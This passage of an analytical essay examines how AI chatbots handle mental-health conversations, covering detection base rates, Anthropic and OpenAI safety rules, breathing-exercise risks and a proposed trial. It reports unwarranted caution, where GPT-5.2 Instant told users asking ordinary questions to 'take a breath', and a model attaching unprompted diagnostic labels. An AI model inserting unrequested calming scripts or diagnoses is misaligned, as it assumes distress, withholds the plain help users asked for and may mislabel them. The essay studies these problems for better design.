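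Human experts also found that the new model gave 39% fewer undesirable replies than the older GPT-4o in difficult mental health conversations. By the automated score, failures fell from 73% to 8%, a drop of 89%. The two figures compare the new model with different older models, so the gap between them doesn't prove that the automated grader was too lenient. The experts' figure is the better guide to what clinicians would notice.

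### What clinicians' disagreement does to a score

The experts who rated replies for OpenAI agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time. Suppose that every reply is either acceptable or unacceptable, and that each expert judges it correctly with probability *p*, independently of the others. Two experts then agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)², so agreement of 71% to 77% requires *p* to be between about 0.82 and 0.87. Even if every reply were acceptable, a single expert would reject 13% to 18% of them. A compliance score of 92% therefore can't mean that any given clinician would approve of 92% of the replies.

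Clinicians agreed more often in the study by Vowels and colleagues, giving the same answer to 89.4% of the scored items. They had trained on the same criteria and were answering narrow questions, many of which nearly always had the same answer. Agreement was only 65.7% when they rated how severe a patient's suicide risk was.

In that study, the automated judge matched the clinicians' consensus on 94.2% of items, and the researchers conclude that it was more consistent than the clinicians, who agreed with each other 89.4% of the time. The comparison is unfair to the clinicians because a consensus removes some individual mistakes. By the formula above, their rate of agreement implies that each clinician would match the right answer about 94% of the time. The judge therefore seems about as good as a typical clinician, which still makes it useful for scoring thousands of conversations.

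Some disagreements between clinicians reflect different approaches to treatment rather than mistakes. Some therapists use grounding to keep a patient present, while others consider it a way of avoiding a traumatic memory. If two out of three clinicians approve of a grounding exercise, a majority vote records it as correct and leaves out the objection, even if the third clinician is the only one who treats dissociation. Developers could publish the vote split and the minority's reasons.

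### "Take a breath"

Users of GPT-5.2 Instant, a fast version of the model behind ChatGPT, complained that it told them to "take a breath" when they only wanted information. For example, someone asking which form to use for a late tax return might first be told to breathe. This is a false positive, because the model treats an ordinary question as a sign of distress.

OpenAI responded in March 2026 with GPT-5.3 Instant. The company acknowledged that the older model could make unwarranted assumptions about how users felt, and said the new one would use fewer phrases that made such assumptions.

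The complaints are good evidence that the phrase annoyed people. They also show that it was a script, because people with quite different questions got the same words. But we can't tell from them how often this happened. With 900 million weekly users, a thousand complaints would be about one for every 900,000 users. Far more people could have been annoyed, because most people who dislike a reply just ignore it.

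Complaints are even weaker evidence about harm, because a lack of them does not show that the advice was safe. Someone for whom slow breathing has become a safety behaviour may be grateful for the reminder, and someone with psychosis who feels calmer and puts off seeing a doctor has no reason to complain.

A detailed complaint can still reveal a possible harm. If someone writes that they felt unreal for an hour after following a grounding exercise, researchers have something specific to look for, as they would with a case report in medicine. A complaint like "Stop telling me to breathe" gives them much less information.

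OpenAI could learn more by randomly removing the suggestion for some users who seem distressed and asking both groups how they feel an hour later. That would measure the average effect, including on people who would never have complained, but the company would also need to record who had panic attacks, dissociation or psychosis.

Changing the model in response to complaints also has drawbacks. The people who complained mostly wanted information, and they are better off without "take a breath" at the start of a reply. But a frightened person who would have welcomed a reminder to breathe may now be less likely to get one. And a model that has stopped using that opening could still suggest a full breathing exercise three messages later to someone who believes that planes are stealing their thoughts.

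## Choosing a response when the person's condition is unknown

A chatbot can't reliably tell from a few messages whether someone has psychosis, panic disorder or no disorder, but it can reply well without a diagnosis. It can ask one question before suggesting an exercise, tell the person when to stop it, and be most cautious when a message could be a sign of something dangerous.

### Why most flags would be wrong

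OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, which is 700 in every million. Imagine a detector that catches 90% of these people (its sensitivity) and correctly ignores 99% of everyone else (its specificity). Among a million users, it would produce these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs of psychosis or mania | 630 | 70 | 700 |
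| No such signs | 9,993 | 989,307 | 999,300 |

About 6% of the flags (630 of 10,623) would be right. The detector wrongly flags 1% of the people without signs, but there are so many of them that the false flags would outnumber the correct ones. For half the flags to be right, the detector's specificity would have to be about 99.94%.

The accuracy figures are assumptions. OpenAI's method is probably stricter, since a detector with 99% specificity would flag about 1% of users even if nobody had psychosis, which is 14 times the rate OpenAI reported.

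A flag that is right 6% of the time can still be useful, because it picks out people who are about 85 times as likely as the average user to show these signs. Its usefulness depends on what the chatbot does next. Asking 9,993 people an unnecessary question about their sleep takes each of them a few seconds, but telling them that they may be psychotic would frighten or insult many of them.

The detector's flags would be right more often among people who describe strange experiences, provided it stayed as accurate in that group. If 5% of the people who write "nothing feels real" have psychosis, 83% of its flags would be right. But people with panic attacks or dissociation use much the same words, so the detector would probably wrongly flag more people in this group. If its specificity fell to 80%, only 19% of its flags would be right. A company that tested the detector mainly on everyday topics,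 such as recipes and homework, would probably miss this drop in accuracy.

Anthropic acknowledges that users' intentions are often ambiguous. Its tests of single messages about suicide and self-harm include a separate group of unclear cases, such as fiction, research questions and indirect expressions of distress.

Boit and Patil, in *A Prompt Engineering Framework for Large Language Model–Based Mental Health Chatbots*, propose building detection into the chatbot itself. Their design checks each message for risk, keeps a record of the user's state, filters replies before sending them and has therapists oversee the system. The design is a concept, and they call for researchers to test it against a simpler chatbot.

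They also suggest that a chatbot could detect rising anxiety in someone's voice and start a grounding exercise. This would still be a scripted response, though with a better trigger. Even if the software detects anxiety correctly, that doesn't show whether grounding suits the person.

### Using earlier messages

A second clue can make a flag much more reliable. Suppose a flagged user wrote yesterday that they hadn't slept for three nights, and correctly flagged users are five times as likely to write this as wrongly flagged ones. The chance that the flag is right then rises from 6% to 24%.

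The calculation works only if the second clue adds new information. A novelist writing about a character with mania might mention sleepless nights in ten messages. A chatbot that counted each mention as new evidence would rate the novelist as almost certainly ill.

In May 2026 OpenAI said it had trained ChatGPT to recognise warning signs that build up over a long conversation, so that it treats an innocent-looking request differently if the user has already hinted at suicide. For signs spread across several conversations, ChatGPT uses safety summaries written by a separate model. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised the company on when to create a summary, how much earlier conversation to include and how long ChatGPT should use it.

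OpenAI reported these improvements in the rate of safe responses, using test conversations that imitated high-risk situations:

| Test | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Within one long conversation | 50% | 16% |
| Across conversations, with GPT-5.5 Instant | 39% | 52% |

OpenAI did not publish the starting rates, so it is hard to tell how good the results are. A 50% improvement could mean that safe responses rose from 60% to 90%, or from 20% to 30%. The company also deliberately chose difficult cases, as it did in its October 2025 tests.

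OpenAI also ran more than 4,000 evaluations of the summaries, which scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. Factual mistakes matter because a summary can affect later conversations. If a summary wrongly recorded that a student researching overdoses for an essay had talked about taking an overdose, ChatGPT might treat the student's next question about painkillers as a danger sign. The time limit on summaries reduces this risk. In everyday chats, users showed no meaningful preference between replies written with and without the summaries.

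Safety summaries don't help much with choosing an exercise. OpenAI doesn't intend them as a general long-term memory, so they wouldn't record that slow breathing gave someone a panic attack last month. Users may be able to record this themselves. Anthropic, for example, lets people save personal preferences for Claude and have it remember earlier chats. A note such as "Breathing exercises make me panic, so please don't suggest them" would be more useful than guessing the person's diagnosis.

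### Anthropic's rules on diagnoses and questions

Even if a chatbot correctly suspects psychosis, it still has to decide what to tell the user. Anthropic publishes the system prompts for its Claude apps, the instructions Claude receives at the start of every conversation. All the versions below tell Claude to watch for signs of psychosis or dissociation, avoid reinforcing false beliefs and share its concerns openly, but they differ on what Claude may say and ask.

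| Model and date of prompt (2026) | Bans naming an undisclosed diagnosis | Tells Claude to avoid safety assessment questions | Discourages more than one question per reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7, 16 April | No | Yes | Yes |
| Fable 5, 9 June | Yes | No | Yes |
| Fable 5.1, 1 September | Yes | No | No |
| Opus 5, 9 November | No | Yes | Yes |

Under the April rule in Anthropic's *System Prompts*, when Claude suspects a mental health crisis, it should express its concern directly and offer resources instead of asking safety assessment questions. Anthropic had left this rule out of the Fable models before September, since it is missing from *Системные подсказки Claude Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) still includes it. That prompt also states that Claude cannot diagnose anyone, but it does not specifically forbid Claude to name a condition. Users can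 switch models during a conversation, so the same person could get a direct question about suicide from one model and not from the other.

Anthropic's explanation for the ban on naming diagnoses in the Fable prompts is that Claude relies on what the user writes and can't verify it, and that attributing someone's feelings to a condition they haven't mentioned is a diagnostic claim even in casual conversation. The ban was also a response to a problem reported in Anthropic's June 2026 system card, which describes the model's tests. Mythos 5, the same underlying model as Fable 5, was more likely than an earlier model to introduce labels such as depression. Changing the system prompt reduced this.

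The high rate of false positives supports the ban. If Claude named psychosis whenever a detector like the hypothetical one flagged someone, it would be wrong about 94% of the time.

Claude can usually follow both the ban and the instruction to share its concerns if it describes what the person has written. It could reply, "You've told me that planes are taking your thoughts and that you've hardly slept. I'm worried about you, and I think a doctor should see you today." This gives the person a reason to get help, and Claude doesn't have to claim to know the cause.

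But the ban can also keep useful information from people. The woman who keeps asking a chatbot whether she hit someone with her car may not learn that OCD has an effective treatment, because Claude can't tell her that her repeated checking resembles OCD unless she mentions it first. Claude can still suggest a therapist and describe the cycle of doubt and reassurance. A better rule might let Claude mention a condition as one possibility to discuss with a professional, but still forbid it to tell someone that they have it.

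Anthropic gives no reason in the prompts for the rule against safety assessment questions. One possible reason is that a list of questions about plans and methods can feel like an interrogation. Another is that a chatbot can't do much with the answers. A clinician who hears that a patient has a plan can stay in the room and arrange an admission, while a chatbot can only urge the person to contact someone. The chatbot might also drop the subject if the person falsely answers "no".

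The argument for asking is that the right reply depends on the answer. Someone who wants to hurt themselves to relieve tension needs a different reply from someone who plans to die tonight. Anthropic's September system card lists asking users directly about suicidal thoughts as an improvement in Mythos 5.1, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5.1. This seems to conflict with the rule that was still in the Opus 5 prompt two months later.

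Anthropic's test scores don't settle the question. Fable 5.1 behaved appropriately from start to finish in 60% of long simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm without its system prompt, and in 94% with it. Opus 5 scored 69% without its prompt and 90% with it. The scores with the prompts had margins of error of 7 and 9 percentage points, respectively, so the difference between them could easily be due to chance. It is also impossible to isolate the effect of this rule, because the prompts contain many other instructions.

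All four prompts seem to allow asking whether breathing exercises have helped before, because that isn't a safety assessment in the usual sense. It's less clear whether they allow a question such as "Are you safe where you are?", because Anthropic doesn't define "safety assessment".

### When to offer an exercise

The decision to offer a script depends on how likely it is to be unsuitable and how much harm it would do. Let *p* be the chance that the script is contraindicated for the person writing. Let *b* be the average benefit to people who can safely use it, and *h* the average harm to people who can't. If the chatbot offers it to many similar people, the average gain per person is:

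(1 − *p*)*b* − *ph*

This is positive when *p* is below *b*/(*b* + *h*). If the harm is ten times the benefit (*b* = 1 and *h* = 10), the limit is 1/11, or about 9%. If the harm equals the benefit, the limit is 50%. If someone could die because the exercise delays an ambulance, *h* might be 1,000 or more, and the limit is about 0.1% or lower.

This formula compares the script with doing nothing, but a chatbot can usually do something else, such as hold an attentive conversation. If that conversation has an average benefit of *a*, the script has to do better than *a*, and the limit becomes (*b* − *a*)/(*b* + *h*). If *a* is half of *b*, the limit falls from 9% to about 4.5%.

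Trials give only rough estimates of *b* for anxious adults, and the evidence on psychosis and dissociation is too thin to give a reliable value for *h*, so these numbers should not be treated as measurements. The formula is more useful for finding out why people disagree. For example, one clinician might always suggest slow breathing in a chat and another never, even though both think 5% of users react badly, because they disagree about whether a bad reaction means ten unpleasant minutes or a lasting fear of asking for help.

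### What a question can change

If 1,000 people tell a chatbot they feel panicky, and slow breathing is contraindicated for 150 of them, *p* is 15%. That is above the 9% limit, so the chatbot shouldn't offer the exercise to everyone.

Now suppose the chatbot first asks, "Have you tried breathing exercises before, and did they help or make things worse?" Of the 150 people with a contraindication, 90 answer that the exercises made things worse, and so do 34 of the other 850. The chatbot offers slow breathing to the remaining 876, of whom 60 have a contraindication. For this group, *p* is 6.8%, which is below the limit.

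The chatbot can also reduce *h* by adding an instruction such as "Stop if you feel dizzier, more frightened or further away." If this cuts the average harm from 10 to 4, the limit rises to 1/5, or 20%, and the exercise becomes worth offering even if the chatbot doesn't ask the question. The table compares the total gain for all 1,000 people.

| Approach | Calculation | Total gain |
|---|---|---|
| Offer the exercise to everyone | 850 − 150 × 10 | −650 |
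| Ask first | 816 − 60 × 10 | 216 |
| Offer it to everyone with a stop instruction | 850 − 150 × 4 | 250 |
| Ask first and add a stop instruction | 816 − 60 × 4 | 576 |

When asked, some people will close the app rather than answer. If those people are typical of the group and get no benefit, asking with a stop instruction still does better than offering everyone the exercise with the same instruction, unless more than about 57% of people leave.

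Asking how past exercises went and telling people to stop if they feel worse won't prevent every kind of harm. Someone who has never tried a breathing exercise can't report how it went. A man who uses slow breathing to stop himself from fainting will say that it helps, so his answer won't show that it is a safety behaviour. The instruction to stop won't help someone with untreated psychosis who feels calmer and decides not to see a doctor.

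### Practical options and their evidence

Some of these options have direct support from trials, while others are reasonable precautions with little evidence behind them.

| Option | What it is meant to do | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ask what has helped or backfired | Avoid an exercise that has already gone badly | Tested as part of a larger meditation system |
| Offer a choice | Let people avoid sensations or senses that upset them | Not tested in the main exercise trials, which assigned the exercises |
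| Keep eyes open and attention outward | Make the exercise easier to stop and less focused on the body | A similar exercise helped anxious adults, but so did a body scan |
| Say when to stop | Reduce the harm from a bad reaction | Not tested in the breathing trials |
| Check the result | Catch a bad reaction early | Not tested separately in the chatbot trials |
| Offer no exercise | Avoid the risk altogether | Tested as a comparison; anxious adults improved more with an exercise |
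| Bring in a person | Provide someone who can see what is happening and act | Most suicidal callers said a crisis line helped, but that study had no comparison group |

The best evidence for asking first comes from *MindfulAgents* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system that writes guided meditations. Four mindfulness experts helped design it and explained that experienced teachers often ask people about their progress, difficulties and intentions before a session. The system asks about the user's emotional state, past experience of meditation and any questions about technique, then adapts a template the experts have approved.

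In a study of 13 people, the system increased engagement and self-awareness and reduced momentary stress. In a four-week study of 62 people, its users kept meditating more and became more mindful than users of a comparison version. But Wu and colleagues tested the questions together with personalised meditations, so the benefit may have come from either. Engagement is also a poor measure of whether asking prevents harm, since someone who depends too much on an exercise would score highly.

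If a chatbot offers a choice, it should be short enough for a frightened person to read. "Would you rather look around the room together, or just talk?" is easier to answer than a list of eight techniques. It also makes clear that the person can refuse the exercise without ending the conversation.

Keeping the eyes open has almost no downside, but focusing on one's surroundings isn't always safe. The chatbot should not ask someone who feels watched to notice sounds.

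Checking whether an exercise helped is difficult because most chatbots reply only when the user writes something. The chatbot therefore has to ask in advance, for example with "Try it for a minute, then tell me if you feel better, worse or the same." If the answer is "worse", the chatbot should stop suggesting exercises for now.

Anthropic's June instructions for Fable 5 made this kind of follow-up awkward because they barred Claude from ever asking a user to keep talking to it. The rule was meant to avoid making people dependent. Breunig (2026), in *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, noticed that Anthropic had removed the passage by September. He guessed that the reason might have been that it made conversations end abruptly or, less charitably, that people had used Claude less. A chatbot can ask how an exercise it has just suggested affected someone without encouraging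 them to keep chatting for hours.

Offering no exercise makes sense when the person first needs something else, such as an ambulance, a doctor or a safer place, or when they have asked for company or information. Involving another person is most useful when the right response depends on something that can't be learned from text, such as whether the user looks pale or is making sense. A friend in the next room can check this and is usually quicker to reach than a professional.

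### "I don't feel real and I can't breathe"

Besides panic, a flashback, dissociation or too much cannabis, this message could be a sign of psychosis or of a dangerous physical problem, such as:

- an asthma attack or a severe allergic reaction
- a heart attack or a blood clot in the lungs
- carbon monoxide poisoning, which can cause confusion and breathlessness, and is more likely if other people in the building also feel ill
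- an overdose or a reaction to a drug

A chatbot can't hear wheezing or see someone's lips turn blue. Being able to type doesn't rule out an emergency, because a person too breathless to speak may still manage a short message.

The common instruction to "take a deep breath in for four seconds" is a poor way to start. Someone having an asthma attack may lose time they should spend using an inhaler. Someone who is already over-breathing may take in even more air and feel dizzier. Someone who has just written that they can't breathe may become more frightened if they can't follow the instruction.

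A better first reply would be:

> "That sounds frightening. Call emergency services now if you're struggling to speak, your chest hurts, your lips look blue or grey, your face or tongue is swelling, or you feel faint. Call them too if you've taken an overdose. If you might be breathing in fumes, get outside first. If someone is nearby, ask them to stay with you. Has this happened before?"

The emergency advice comes before the question because the person may never send another message. The reply lists warning signs instead of asking about each one, so the person can act without waiting for the chatbot. It contains only one question and doesn't name a diagnosis, so it fits both sets of Anthropic's rules. But it is long for someone in distress, so a developer should test whether people read and understand it.

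The decision rule also puts the emergency advice before an exercise. Even if only 2% of people who send this message are having a medical emergency, that is 20 times the 0.1% limit for a harm 1,000 times as large as the benefit, so an exercise is a bad substitute for the advice. Once the person has read the advice and has none of the warning signs, an emergency is less likely but still possible.

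What the chatbot should do next depends on the answer:

- **"No, it's never happened before."** New breathlessness needs prompt medical advice, even if it may turn out to be panic. The chatbot should help the person contact a doctor or an urgent medical line, and repeat that they should call an ambulance if it gets worse.
- **"Yes, it's my asthma."** They should follow their asthma plan and use their reliever inhaler as prescribed. If it isn't helping or they don't have it, they need emergency help.
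- **"Yes, I get panic attacks, and my doctor has checked my heart."** The chatbot can ask whether this feels like the usual attacks and what has helped or backfired before. If slow breathing has helped, it can suggest breathing gently, without taking deep breaths. If the person believes they would die without the exercise, it would be better to keep them company while the attack passes.
- **"It happens when I remember the assault."** The chatbot should first find out whether the person is somewhere safe now. It can then offer a choice between talking and looking around the room with open eyes, and ask how they feel after one or two objects.
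- **"I took an edible an hour ago."** They shouldn't drive or stay alone. They need urgent help if they become very drowsy, have chest pain or don't know what they took. Otherwise a calm person beside them will probably be more useful than a list of senses.
- **"Yes, because they replaced the real world."** The chatbot should avoid agreeing, ask whether someone can be with them, and recommend a medical assessment today. A calming exercise can wait.

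The person's answers will often be unclear. They may write "idk" or mention a panic attack and cannabis in the same sentence. The chatbot should then choose the reply that is safe if the most serious likely explanation is true, which usually means suggesting that the person get medical advice and have someone nearby. It shouldn't keep asking questions to find the exact cause.

A person who has had dozens of panic attacks may find the emergency advice annoying or alarming. If they have said that a doctor has examined them and that this attack feels the same as the others, the chatbot can shorten the advice to "Get help if this feels different from your usual attacks." If they ask for reassurance about their heart in every attack, repeating the full advice may help keep their anxiety going.

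### Whether caution withholds cheap help

The most obvious objection is that this caution keeps a free and useful exercise from millions of people to protect a small number. Short exercises lower anxiety on average, and people can do them in a few minutes without an appointment. If chatbots add questions and warnings to every suggestion, many people may stop reading before they reach the exercise.

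The objection holds for people with ordinary stress. If a student is nervous about an exam tomorrow and mentions no other problem, *p* may be 1% or 2%, well below the 9% limit. The chatbot can suggest a gentle breathing exercise straight away and add that it's fine to stop. It needs to ask a question first only when the message contains signs that the exercise may be unsuitable, such as feeling unreal, new physical symptoms, strange beliefs or a bad experience with relaxation.

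Even then, asking usually delays the exercise by only one message. In the example of the 1,000 panicky people, the chatbot still offers it to 876. The other 124 have all written that the exercise made them feel worse, so few of them would have wanted it.

The objection becomes much stronger if the harm is smaller than assumed. If a bad reaction does only twice as much harm as the exercise usually does good, the limit for *p* rises to 33%, and offering the exercise to nearly everyone makes sense. Leaflets and apps have given people breathing exercises for years, and most users probably come to no harm. But hardly anyone has tracked what happens to people who try an exercise while psychotic or dissociating, so we can learn little from this experience about the group that matters most.

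### A trial that could settle it

A company could test the two main precautions in the same trial. It would recruit users who agreed in advance to take part and, when they next wrote that they were distressed, randomly assign them to one of four versions of the reply:

| | No stop instruction | Stop instruction |
|---|---|---|
| **Exercise straight away** | Version A | Version B |
| **One question first** | Version C | Version D |

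Comparing groups A and B with C and D would show whether asking helps, and comparing A and C with B and D would show the effect of the stop instruction. Everyone would get emergency advice when the message called for it. A fifth group that got an attentive conversation without an exercise would show whether the exercise adds anything.

Before the trial, the researchers need to record who has panic disorder, PTSD, dissociation or past psychosis. They should then ask everyone, including those who close the app, how they feel after ten minutes and again the next day. Besides measuring anxiety, they need to find out whether people felt more unreal, put off seeing a doctor or became reluctant to ask for help.

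If 5% of people got worse with an immediate exercise and 3% with a question first, the trial would need roughly 1,500 people in each group (16 × 0.04 × 0.96 ÷ 0.02²). A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users could easily recruit that many. Detecting the same difference among people with a condition that affects 5% of participants would take about 31,000 in each group. Deliberately recruiting people with that condition, with clinicians available to help them, would require far fewer participants.

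Detecting rare harms would require monitoring after the trial. The company could send a short follow-up to a random sample of people who had received an exercise, and have independent clinicians review any serious reports. If 30,000 people answered and none reported a serious reaction, the true rate among people like them would probably be below about 1 in 10,000. People who had the worst reactions might not answer, so the company should also compare how many people given each version stopped responding.

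Before starting the study, the researchers should decide which results would change the chatbot's behaviour. If offering the exercise immediately helped as many people as asking the extra question first, and caused no more harm in the vulnerable groups, the company should drop the question. If the question prevented bad reactions without driving many people away, the chatbot should ask it by default when a message contains warning signs.
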